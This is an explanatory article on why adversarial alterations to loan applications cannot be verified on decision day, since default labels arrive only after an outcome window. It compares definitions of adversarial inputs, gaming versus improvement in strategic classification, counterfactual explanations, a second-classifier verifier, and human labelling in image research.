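# Verifying adversarial inputs when the true label is only known later: loan default and similar decisions

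## Credit models, altered applications and labels that arrive later

Credit scoring uses facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Lenders have used statistical models for this for decades, and the model's score now often decides the application or nearly decides it. Some applicants respond by changing what they enter. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed to get a particular answer from a model. Computer scientists have studied such inputs mostly with pictures, which a person can check by eye, but a credit model forecasts an event that is a year or two away. The lender has to decide before then, so any check on a suspicious application has to work without the outcome.

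### How a credit model learns from old loans

Credit models work on tabular data, in which each row is one case and each column is a named field. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on models that use tabular data, uses a bank loan application as its example. Income is a number, marital status and employment type are categories, and the field for previous loans may be empty. A tabular decision system is a model that takes such a row and returns a decision or a score.

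The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, describes the usual way to build a credit model in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter (text dated March 2007) for its examiners of credit card lending. The modeller first collects old accounts whose outcomes the bank already knows, normally at least 1,000 good ones and 1,000 bad ones. The modeller also includes about 750 rejected applicants and has to guess how they would have paid. The modeller then looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, and cuts what may be hundreds of candidates to a short list, such as past payment record, current debts, time at the present address and time with the present employer. Each answer earns points, which add up to a score. Before the bank uses the model, someone who did not design it checks that it also ranks borrowers correctly on accounts that the modeller kept back.

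A credit score only ranks applicants. To convert a score into a probability, the bank looks at how often past borrowers with similar scores failed to pay and adjusts for the population it lends to now. This gives the probability of default, the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a fixed period. The bank then sets a cut-off and refuses applicants whose probability is above it, though some banks send borderline cases to a human reviewer.

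Newer models replace the points with a neural network or something similar, but the order of events is the same. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. Each loan has a final status, either Fully Paid or Charged Off (the lender has given up on the debt). They trained three kinds of model on 80% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The most accurate kinds classified about 83% of the test loans correctly. One of these, a transformer, flagged about 76% of the loans that went bad, and about 54% of the loans it flagged did go bad. The researchers could calculate these percentages only because every loan had already ended.

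Machine-learning researchers call that final status the true label, meaning the real outcome that the model is meant to predict. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), a model is trained on labeled examples and then deployed on "new, unlabeled data samples". A photograph is usually unlabeled because nobody has written its label down yet, whereas a new loan application has no label because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

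### What counts as default, and how long it takes to find out

Under the Basel Framework, the international bank capital standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a borrower is in default when they are more than 90 days past due on a material debt, or when the bank considers them unlikely to pay in full unless it seizes collateral or takes similar steps. Signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay include bankruptcy, a charge-off, and a forced restructuring in which the bank forgives or postpones part of the debt. For consumer loans, national supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180.

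So the label is partly a matter of convention. A borrower who falls 100 days behind and then pays everything back has defaulted under a 90-day rule but not under a 180-day one. The FDIC notes that banks building their own models define a "bad" account differently, and that a bank's definition for scoring need not match the one it uses for accounting. Definitions also differ in which debts count. The Basel rules let a bank assess consumer loans individually, so that default on one does not put the borrower's other loans in default. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* explains that credit-bureau scores instead predict whether a person will go 90 or more days past due on *any* obligation. Somebody who keeps up the car loan can therefore still count as a default because of a credit card. In what follows, default means failure to repay as the lender defines it, commonly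 90 days past due within a fixed period.

That fixed period, called the outcome window, is the number of months that must pass after the lender makes a loan before its label is final. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) gives the usual length as 18 to 24 months and uses VantageScore, a joint product of the three big US credit bureaus, as an example. The bureaus built its first version from about 15 million credit files, taking each person's characteristics as of June 2003 and checking the same people's accounts as of June 2005. The Federal Reserve's own study in that report used 18 months. VantageScore's *Lender FAQs* describe the same procedure for a later version, which used 45 million files from 2014 to 2016 and checked who had defaulted within 24 months. FICO, the best-known US score, also uses a 24-month window.

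The window does not have to be 24 months. The Basel rules base the probability of default on one-year default rates for companies and governments, with separate provisions for consumer lending. Any window shorter than the loan's term can miss later defaults. A home loan may run for 30 years, and a borrower who stops paying in year five is labelled good in a 24-month data set. A longer window could include that default, but the modeller would have to learn from even older loans.

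With a 24-month window, a lender building a model today can't train it on the complete record of any loan less than two years old. The lender must also wait two years to find out how well the model did on this month's applicants. The FDIC recommends that banks use benchmarking before outcomes are known, comparing the model's output with another prediction or data source. It warns that a disagreement doesn't show the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction.

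The probability of default is an estimate. The BIS text describes such estimates as likely to contain "unpredictable errors" and requires banks to add a safety margin to them.

### Who changes an application, and why

Definitions of an adversarial input vary in a way that matters for loans. The EU AI Act refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". He and colleagues give a formal version, in which a change δ to a row *x* with true label *y* produces a new row *x*<sub>adv</sub> = *x* + δ that still resembles *x*. The new row is adversarial if *f*(*x*<sub>adv</sub>) ≠ *y*, where *f* is the model. This is easy to test in a benchmark, where the dataset includes *y*, but nobody can test it on a live loan application, because *y* is not yet known.

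In NIST's definition, the attacker modifies a sample so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. This definition suits lending better. From here on, an adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that the model gives the answer the sender wants, whether or not that answer turns out to be wrong. An altered row is a table row with one or more fields changed from their original values.

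The applicant has the most obvious reason to produce such a row. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) consider a bank customer whom the model would turn down and who enters false information to get the loan. They assume a fairly subtle attacker, who leaves income alone because an expert reviewer will check it closely, and instead changes fields that the reviewer considers unimportant but the model uses, such as the number of pets. They treat changing the salary as the naive attack.

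Real applicants seem to be naive in this sense. Martin (2026), in *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*, reported on a survey of 1,018 Australians, 18% of whom said they had used AI to create or alter paperwork for a home loan. The share was 10% for bank statements, 9% for employment documents and 6% for payslips or other proof of income. Among Gen Z respondents, the overall share was 56%. Despite its headline, Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) notes that the survey did not separate people who used AI to prepare truthful documents from people who falsified them, so a fraud rate cannot be calculated from the 18%.

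The survey firm's head of research, Mansour Soltani, told Martin that higher interest rates have reduced how much people can borrow, especially first-home buyers, and that some respond by inflating their income or understating their expenses. Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that when the gap between earnings and the loan feels impossible, some people see an altered payslip as a shortcut. Forging documents has also become easier. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT, observed that a convincing forgery used to require specialist software or design skills.

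An applicant of this kind needs no knowledge of machine learning, only a suspicion that a higher income helps. Researchers usually test models against a much better-informed opponent, one who can compute which small change moves the model's answer most. Niewzwaag and colleagues did this but limited the attacker to fields that an applicant could plausibly influence: annual income, the ratio of debt to income, credit card balances and how much of the credit limit they use, the stated purpose of the loan, and the postcode. Under two such attacks, their simplest model, a logistic regression, predicted about 15,900 defaults, down about 7% from about 17,200 on the unaltered rows. The researchers altered old loans, so they could look up which borrowers had defaulted, but a lender assessing a new application doesn't yet have that information.

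### One application with fixed numbers

The example throughout is an invented case. An applicant has a true income of 38,000 but states 52,000 on the form. The lender's model estimates the probability of default from the row of application data, and the lender refuses any application with an estimate above 8%. The outcome window is 24 months.

| | Stated income | Estimated probability of default | Decision |
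|---|---|---|---|
| True row | 38,000 | 12% | Refuse |
| Altered row | 52,000 | 4% | Approve |

All these figures are fictional, and real models would react more or less strongly than this to the same lie.

Suppose the lender suspects something and wants to know, on the day of the decision, whether the model has made a mistake. The model predicts whether the borrower will default within 24 months, so checking the prediction requires knowing what the borrower will do. Nobody knows that yet, including the loan officer, the regulator, the people who built the model and the applicant. The applicant knows that the stated income is false, and the lender might find this out, but even the applicant doesn't know whether they will default. People who lie about their income often mean to repay, and some of them do.

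When a lender assesses a loan application, the true label doesn't exist yet, because whether the applicant defaults depends partly on layoffs, illnesses and decisions that have not happened. Investigators could establish the applicant's income, debts and employment exactly, which would give the lender a much better forecast, but it would still be a forecast. This differs from cases where the label exists but is expensive to obtain. When a model classifies a lump on a scan as harmless, the tissue is already malignant or benign. A biopsy costs money, takes a few days and is unpleasant, but a pathologist can usually tell from it which it is, even if someone tampered with the scan to fool the model.

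Other labels can never be observed. A lender that approves a loan at one interest rate cannot find out whether the same borrower would have repaid at a lower one, because the loan was made at only one rate. The borrower's probability of default on decision day cannot be observed either. After 24 months the lender will know whether the borrower defaulted, but not whether the right probability was 12%, 4% or something else.

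The label in the example is of neither kind, because it can't be obtained on decision day at any price. It will exist 24 months later if the lender makes the loan, but a refused loan never gets a label. The lender makes the loan based on the altered row, and would have refused it if the applicant had stated 38,000.

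## What it would mean to verify an adversarial input

"Verifying" the application in the example could mean at least four things: checking whether the stated income is true, whether changing 38,000 to 52,000 turned a refusal into an approval, whether the approval is a mistake, or whether the applicant's chance of repaying changed along with the income field. An employer or a tax office can confirm the income. Anyone with access to the model and both rows can check whether the decision changed by running the model on each row. The last two questions depend on what the borrower would do over the next 24 months.

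### One example, three ways

Suppose three applicants each start with a true income of 38,000 and a 12% probability of default, which the model estimates correctly. One falsely reports an income of 52,000. Another gets a raise to 52,000 and reports it. The third still earns 38,000 and says so, but rents a post office box in a wealthier district and truthfully gives it as a postal address. People with addresses in that district have repaid more often, so the model's estimate for the third applicant falls to 7%, just under the 8% cut-off.

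| | Are the stated facts true? | Does the decision flip? | Real chance of default afterwards | Is approval a mistake under the 8% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False income | No | Yes | 12% | Yes |
| Real raise | Yes | Yes | 4% | No |
| New postal address | Yes | Yes | 12% | Yes |

The 4% after the raise is also an assumption. The model learned it from people who already earned 52,000, and someone who has only just reached that income may be a worse risk.

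The liar and the applicant with the raise send the lender identical rows. A program that reads only the row has to treat them alike, however accurate it is, even though only one approval is sound. The lender could tell them apart by calling their employers, but checking facts wouldn't help with the third applicant, whose post office box really exists.

It also matters whether a mistake is judged by the lender's rule or by the outcome. Approving someone with a 12% chance of default breaks the rule, so it is a mistake on the day it happens. Judged by the outcome, the approval will usually look fine, because 88 out of 100 such borrowers repay. The lender still refuses them because one default can cost more than the interest on several good loans.

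*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses "verification" only for the flip in the model's output. The method samples from the rows a person could reach through permitted changes, including knock-on changes in other fields, and checks whether the output changes. It needs only query access to the model. A lender could use it to establish that a new postal address is enough to get approved, but not to find out whether people who rent post office boxes repay their loans.

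### Three definitions and the labels they need

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing definitions of a successful adversarial input into three types. They write *h* for the model, *c* for the function that gives every input its true label, *x* for the original input and *x′* for the altered one, which must stay close to *x*. The three definitions differ in what *h*(*x′*), the model's answer to the altered input, must disagree with.

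| Definition | The altered input is adversarial if | What a tester needs besides *h*(*x′*) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*) | The model's answer to the original; no true label |
| Corrupted instance | *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*) | The true label of the original |
| Error region | *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x′*) | The true label of the altered input |

For a row that contains a lie, it isn't obvious what *c*(*x′*) refers to. It could be the outcome for somebody who really earns 52,000, or the outcome for the applicant who sent the row. On the first reading the lie may involve no error at all, because approving a person who really earns 52,000 is correct. A model that was right about every truthful row would then count as impossible to fool, and would still lend to the liar. The lender's money goes to the applicant, so *c*(*x′*) here means what this applicant does after the change.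 A lie then normally leaves the label where it was. (There are exceptions: a lender that sets the loan amount by stated income may lend the liar more than they can afford, which makes default likelier.)

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together make all three definitions pick out the same inputs. One is initial correctness, *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*), meaning that the model was right about the original input. The other is truth proximity, *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x′*), meaning that the alteration didn't change the true label. If only truth proximity holds, corrupted instance and error region still agree, but prediction change can differ from them.

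Neither condition is safe to assume in lending. Take 100 applicants of each kind from the example, and count a refusal as a prediction of default and an approval as a prediction of repayment. The definitions then give these numbers of successful attacks:

| Per 100 applicants | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| False income | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Real raise | 100 | 12 | 4 |
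| New postal address | 100 | 12 | 12 |

Everyone counts under the prediction-change definition, because every decision flips. But 88 of the 100 liars would have repaid, so judged by the outcome, the model was wrong to refuse them and right to approve them after the lie. Only the 12 liars who default count under the other two definitions. Among the people who got a raise, 12 would have defaulted at their old income and 4 default at their new one, so truth proximity fails for at least 8 people.

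Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the model is wrong about the altered input. They point out that a model that is always right has no adversarial inputs under this definition but can still count as fragile under the other two. For example, such a model would refuse some applicants on their old income and correctly approve them after a raise, which would count as a successful attack under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions.

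They also calculated how much the definitions can differ in a simple setting. Every field is yes or no with equal probability, and both the model and the true labeling are rules that answer yes only if every field on a list is yes. If the model's list has |*h*| fields, an attacker must change |*h*|/2 + 2<sup>−|*h*|</sup> fields on average to flip the prediction. Causing an error takes at most 1 + min(|*h*|, |*c*|) changes on average, where |*c*| is the length of the true list. Suppose a lender's model answers yes only if ten fields are all yes, when only two of them matter. Flipping the decision takes about five changes on average, but causing an error takes at most three, so a tester who counted only flips would overestimate the model's robustness.

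### Labels inherited from old loans

Researchers rarely use the error-region definition in practice. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that it typically cannot be measured, because altered inputs usually come without labels. They use the corrupted-instance definition instead.

Experiments on tabular data commonly do the same. The experimenter takes a loan that ended years ago, edits some fields, runs the model on the altered row and checks the prediction against what the original borrower did. In the formula from He and colleagues, *f*(*x*<sub>adv</sub>) ≠ *y*, the label *y* comes from the original row and is reused for the altered one. Some published figures don't require a label at all. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that their logistic regression predicted fewer defaults under attack by comparing the model's predictions with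 and without the attack.

Inheriting the label assumes that whatever the edit represents would not have changed the borrower's outcome. This is reasonable for lies, which are a large part of what Niewzwaag and colleagues have in mind, since they describe applicants who strategically alter self-reported inputs. But their attacker could also change credit card balances, and a borrower can lower a balance either by misreporting it or by paying it off. The edit in the data is the same in both cases. Someone who pays off a card may well have become a better risk, and a model that responds to this is working properly. If the original borrower defaulted, though, the experiment still counts the edit as an attack that fooled the model.

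So an error rate from such an experiment is best read as the model's error rate when applicants lie. A lender can use it to see how many past defaulters would have been approved if they had overstated their income, which helps in choosing between models. On the day of the decision, though, the lender could apply only the definition based on a change in prediction. Some researchers do consider such a change a fault in the model, whatever happens to the label. But to detect it, the lender would still need the applicant's true data for comparison, which a lying applicant doesn't supply.

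### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes the score but not the chance of repayment, while improvement changes both. In the example, the false income and the new postal address are gaming, and the raise is improvement.

Computer scientists came to this distinction through game theory. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to select pupils, but this would stop working once parents heard about it and bought books that nobody reads. The researchers model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, having seen it, may change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection will make a change that wins acceptance if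 it costs less than 2. Jury anticipates this response when choosing the classifier.

For a lender, this means raising the income it requires. Suppose applicants can easily overstate their income by up to 14,000, but a larger lie would expose them. A lender satisfied with a true income of 45,000 should then require 59,000, because everyone who really earns 45,000 or more can claim that much. This works well if everyone exaggerates, but it rejects an honest applicant who earns 50,000. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, near-optimal strategy for the decision-maker, Jury, when the costs of gaming are "separable", as when moving from 50 books to 100 costs only the price of the extra books. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the best strategy is NP-hard. On real data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier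 even when spammers did only a little gaming.

In this game, Jury tries to classify Contestant correctly based on Contestant's original features. In the notation above, Jury wants *h*(*x′*) = *c*(*x*), and a failure is exactly a corrupted instance. The game therefore treats every change in features as gaming, even when an applicant gets a raise and becomes a better risk.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make room for that applicant by adding a causal model, which specifies what influences what. A person's change is an intervention in this model, and the question is whether it affects only the prediction or also the outcome. For a single borrower, their measure of improvement amounts to

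improvement = P(repays after changing to *x′*, having started at *x*) − P(repays, having started at *x* and changed nothing).

The raise scores 0.96 − 0.88 = 0.08. The new postal address scores zero. The lie also scores zero because it changes only the form, not the applicant's income.

This measure compares two versions of the same person. The borrower who got the raise will repay or default with the raise, and nobody will see what they would have done without it. The measure requires the difference between two probabilities, but the lender learns at most one of the two outcomes, so waiting 24 months doesn't settle whether a particular applicant gamed or improved.

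Old data can't settle it without further assumptions either. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that selects applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may simply contribute more. Either would produce the same correlation, but an applicant who starts contributing becomes more skilled only in the first case. They prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. They also show that knowing which fields are causal isn't enough. In one constructed case, the classifier uses only a symptom of the outcome, yet people respond by improving, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom alone.

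The distinction matters in practice when a lender tells refused applicants how to reverse an automated decision, advice that researchers call algorithmic recourse. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) object in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that the usual methods aim only to get the applicant accepted. A lender that recommended the post office box and promised to accept applicants who followed the advice would be making what they call "a binding commitment to misclassification".

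They compared the usual methods with their own, which recommends only changes that should improve the real outcome, on four data sets with 200 individuals in each of ten runs. In the three data sets where gaming was possible and advantageous, the usual methods got people accepted, but improvement rates were close to zero. In one of these, which concerned programmers, the usual methods always recommended improving the look of the GitHub profile, for example with more commits, whereas the new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. In the fourth data set, every field was a cause of the outcome, and one of the usual methods led to improvement, but only about half the time because it aimed only for a 50% threshold.

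Gaming advice was easier to follow but less durable. When the researchers fitted other, equally accurate models to the same data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed it, but they accepted people who had really improved almost as often as the original model did. A bank that gives gaming advice and regularly refits its model would therefore often refuse people who had followed that advice.

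König and colleagues could report improvement rates because they had written the causal rules that generated the outcomes, which let them simulate the same person with and without the change. Their method depends on such causal knowledge, which they say is rarely available in practice. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which also studies changes that affect the outcome, says that the field "remains far from being applicable in real social settings".

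### When is a counterfactual explanation an attack?

A counterfactual explanation tells somebody how their input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a woman whose application would have succeeded if she had earned €5,000 a year more and had one loan fewer. A program can find such explanations by searching for the row *x′* that minimises

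*d*(*x*, *x′*) + λ · *d′*(*f*(*x′*), *y*<sub>des</sub>).

The first term measures how far the new row is from the original, and the second measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one, *y*<sub>des</sub>. The number λ sets the balance between them. An attacker who wants to get the loan with a small change can solve the same problem.

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) concludes that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that an explanation differs only in using features that mean something to people. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. It also derives limits on how far apart their results can be, and checks these limits on real data.

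Freiesleben disagrees that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same objects. He argues that a classifier that is always right would have no adversarial examples, because no input could make it err, but would still have counterfactual explanations, because for any input there is a nearest one that gets a different answer. So an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual explanation need not be. He adds a lesser difference, which is that a counterfactual should be the closest input with a different answer, whereas an attack still works if it changes the input slightly more than necessary.

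This is convincing if an attack has to cause an error, and it explains why the same search can produce sensible advice in one case and a trick in another. But it makes the distinction depend on the true label. Software can establish today that 52,000, or some lower figure, is the nearest income that gets the loan approved. Whether the row is adversarial depends on whether the approval is wrong. To judge that, Freiesleben relies on a ground truth that he says often comes from expert human evaluation, but no expert can supply it for a new loan. In his example of an attack, the applicant claims two more pets than she has. Pets presumably have no effect on repayment, so the reader can tell without an expert that the right answer hasn't changed. The reader can't tell this for a field that affects repayment, such as income, unless they already know that the applicant is lying.

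### A second classifier as verifier

Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, propose a verification procedure that doesn't need the true label of the altered row. They too want to give useful advice to people with an unfavourable result, and they worry that advice found by searching for whatever moves the model will sometimes just fool it. Their procedure uses two classifiers:

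1. Train the ordinary model *M* on old rows with known outcomes. *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is its estimate of the probability that row *x* belongs to class *i*, for example "repays".
2. Make pairs out of the same old rows. Label a pair 1 if both rows had the same outcome and 0 if they didn't.
3. Train a second classifier, *V*, on the pairs. *V*(*x*, *x′*) estimates the probability that two rows belong to the same class.
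4. For an original row and its altered version, calculate the same probability from *M* alone, as the sum of *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)*M*<sub>i</sub>(*x′*) over all classes.
5. Reject the alteration if the two figures differ by more than a threshold γ.

To choose γ, the researchers took pairs of test rows with different outcomes and set the threshold so that 10% of the pairs would exceed it. They therefore accepted about a 10% chance of rejecting a change that really works.

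Suppose *M* gives the original applicant a 90% chance of default and the altered row a 10% chance. These predictions imply a 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance that the two rows belong to the same class. If the altered row really is a good risk, *V* should also give about 0.18. If the change has only altered *M*'s prediction and the chance of default is still 90%, a good *V* should give about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The gap of 0.64 between the two values reveals the attack. The researchers expect this to work because *V* has a different task from *M*, so an input tuned to mislead *M* should not mislead *V* in the same way.

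They tried it on four data sets: incomes in the US census, law students taking the bar exam, diabetes, and 1,000 German loan applications. They tested their own advice (TAP), two established counterfactual explanation methods, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known way to produce adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of people whom each method moved close to the target at the largest budget reported, before and after the verifier removed suspicious changes.

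| Method | Census income | Bar exam | Diabetes | German loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 81 → 67 | 100 → 100 | 98 → 62 | 100 → 85 |
| Original counterfactual method | 78 → 45 | 99 → 95 | 64 → 35 | 81 → 58 |
| Diverse counterfactuals (DiCE) | 78 → 59 | 100 → 98 | 71 → 47 | 77 → 58 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 7.5 → 0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 0 |

The verifier removed every successful Carlini-Wagner example, which is impressive for the bar exam, where the attack had worked on 99% of people. The attack hadn't worked on anyone in the diabetes data, so there was nothing to remove. The German test set held 10% of the loans, or 100 applications, so the 31% there is at most 31 rows. The attack could also change fields that no applicant can change and produce malformed rows, such as rows with impossible values in a yes/no field, which may have made its examples easier to spot. Friedbaum and colleagues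 don't report an attack designed to fool *M* and *V* together, which an informed opponent would try next.

The percentages for the advice also need care, because they come from *M*'s estimates. Nobody followed the advice, took out a loan and repaid it. The standard for "close to the target" is lenient too. For the German loans, the target was a repayment chance of at least 80%, and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to 0.5 from that target counted as close. If the formula uses natural logarithms, an estimated repayment chance as low as about 34% meets this standard.

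A lender with an 8% cut-off would face a further problem, because both of its estimates are low. In the running example, *M* gives a default probability of 12% before the change and 4% after it, so the sum is 0.12 × 0.04 + 0.88 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85. If the real chance is still 12% after the change, an ideal *V* would give 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.79. The gap is now only 0.06, even though *M*'s second estimate is a third of the real risk. Errors in the models could easily be larger than that. On the German loans, the probabilities from *M* differed from the observed frequencies by 21 percentage points on average.

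Even with better models, the verifier would still need the original row. Friedbaum and colleagues call access to that row their advantage over ordinary detection of adversarial examples. It is an advantage when giving advice, because the adviser starts from the applicant's real situation and knows exactly what the advice would change. But a lender that receives a stated income of 52,000 has only the altered row. If it also had the true row, it could run the model on that, get 12% and refuse the loan without a verifier.

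A lender may sometimes hold both rows, for example when someone it refused at 38,000 reapplies a month later at 52,000. But a liar and an applicant who got a raise would produce the same *pair* of rows, so *V* and *M* would return the same figures for both. The procedure assumes that the person really made the change, so it can't be used to check whether they did.

*V* may not catch the post office box because it learns from the same old loans as *M*. Each of its training pairs consists of two different borrowers, never the same borrower before and after a change, so it learns whether people with one kind of row tend to have the same outcome as people with another. If people with addresses in the wealthier district repaid more often, both classifiers can learn this, agree and pass the new address. Friedbaum and colleagues treat causation as a separate matter, to be handled by restricting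 which fields the advice may change.

Their German results suggest that much then depends on that restriction. At a cost of zero, their method brought 73% of applicants within range of the target by having them close empty bank accounts. Closing an empty account has no obvious effect on whether someone repays a loan, but the figure was still 58% after verification.

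## Why people can check an altered image but not an altered loan application

Researchers who study altered images get the true label by asking people. If someone slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat and a classifier calls it a computer, anyone can see that it still shows a cat. Label-checking means having a person give the right answer to determine whether an input has fooled a model. It doesn't work for loan applications, although people can still help with them in other ways.

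### What people's labels do in image research

The error-region definition requires the true label of the altered input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a "labeling oracle" that gives every input its true label, or puts it in a "garbage class" if nobody could label it. For handwritten digits, the oracle is simply a group of people looking at the digit. Asking people about every altered image is expensive, so most experiments use the prediction-change definition and set a limit, ε, on how far the altered image *x\** may be from the original. The attack succeeds if

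*f*(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖*x\** − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where the size of the change, ‖*x\** − *x*‖, may be the number of altered pixels, for instance, or the largest change to any one pixel.

This test relies on truth proximity, here the assumption that a change this small never alters what the picture shows. People can check this assumption by looking at some of the altered pictures.

If attackers may change an image as much as they like, researchers can't assume that its true label stays the same, so people have to judge every attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a program that labelled a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstained. Attackers could submit any picture. An attack would succeed only if every human judge agreed that the picture obviously showed one of the two and the program confidently gave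 the other label. The organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day because people had to look at them all.

Brown and colleagues chose the task of telling birds from bicycles partly because people can reliably label any picture for it. They also kept only the pictures on which all the labellers agreed. They wanted a model that never makes a confident mistake, and noted that this may be achievable only for unambiguous tasks.

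People's labels can also show that the assumption about small changes is false. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter what a digit is without altering the model's answer. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but models that had learned to ignore small changes still answered 3. Forty people each classified 100 images, which included altered and unaltered digits, and the researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Their automated method succeeded on 55 of 100 digits with a limit on the number of altered pixels, and on 37 of 100 with the larger of two limits on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under that larger limit, and 88% of these edits succeeded.

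They then tested a model that was mathematically proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits after any change within that limit. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched their labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even on images whose correct label had changed. Without people to relabel the images, the model would have appeared to exceed its 87% guarantee.

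Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a measure of distance that matches the true labels is as hard as solving the original classification task. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, so anyone who had it could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. A lender with such a measure could predict every default.

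More recent work also uses people to decide which errors should count against the model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that correctly classified 73.71% of images under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This was about three percentage points better than the previous best. When the researchers showed people the altered images that the model still got wrong, people also misclassified many of them. The researchers call such images invalid, because an image that people can't classify is not a fair test of a model.

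### Images that mislead people too

People sometimes mislabel images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures so that they fooled ten vision models at once, then showed them to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. Each person chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals.

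The alterations might have just made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also tried adding the same patterns upside down. For cats and dogs, 22 of the 35 people did worse with the pattern the right way up. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered to make the models classify it as a dog. They chose the answer that the alteration was aimed at more often than chance would explain.

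People with unlimited time generally still saw what the original picture had shown, so the researchers could say they had fooled the hurried viewers without changing the label. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, again found an influence on people. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and neural networks on such images was weak, and dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and possible answers. People who take their time therefore seldom make the same mistakes as the model, so they are good judges of it.

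Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and they distinguish mistakes from disagreements with people. If a model has to classify a number as prime or not, the right answer is the mathematical one, even if most people would guess wrong. They add that researchers would need a better source of truth than people's own labels to show that an image had fooled unhurried people. Research on loan default needs such a source from the start. Whether a borrower will default also doesn't depend on what people think, but unlike whether a number is prime, it can't be calculated when the lender decides.

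### Why a loan row is different

People can check an image's label because the label is visible in the image, they read it well, and it is already settled when they look. Digits meet these conditions almost perfectly. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Agreement is strong evidence of a digit's true label, because that label is more or less whatever competent readers take it to be. Agreement among loan officers is weaker evidence, because an applicant they all expect to repay can still default.

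The data in a loan application doesn't contain the label, and the label isn't settled when the reviewer looks. If 100 honest applicants have identical data and a 12% probability of default, about 12 will default and 88 will repay, and nothing in the data separates the two groups. No oracle could therefore give each application one correct label. Anyone reading the data could get at most a probability, so the judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest would have to reject every loan application as ambiguous.

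A lie on a loan application also misleads both the model and the reviewer. The pixel changes that fool a classifier usually don't change what an unhurried person sees in the picture, so the person can correct the classifier. But a loan officer who believes a false income of 52,000 on the form should agree with the model that the applicant is a good risk. The better the officer is at judging applications, the more reliably they will agree. Their assessment would be right for a typical applicant who earns 52,000 but would underestimate the risk of this one, who earns less.

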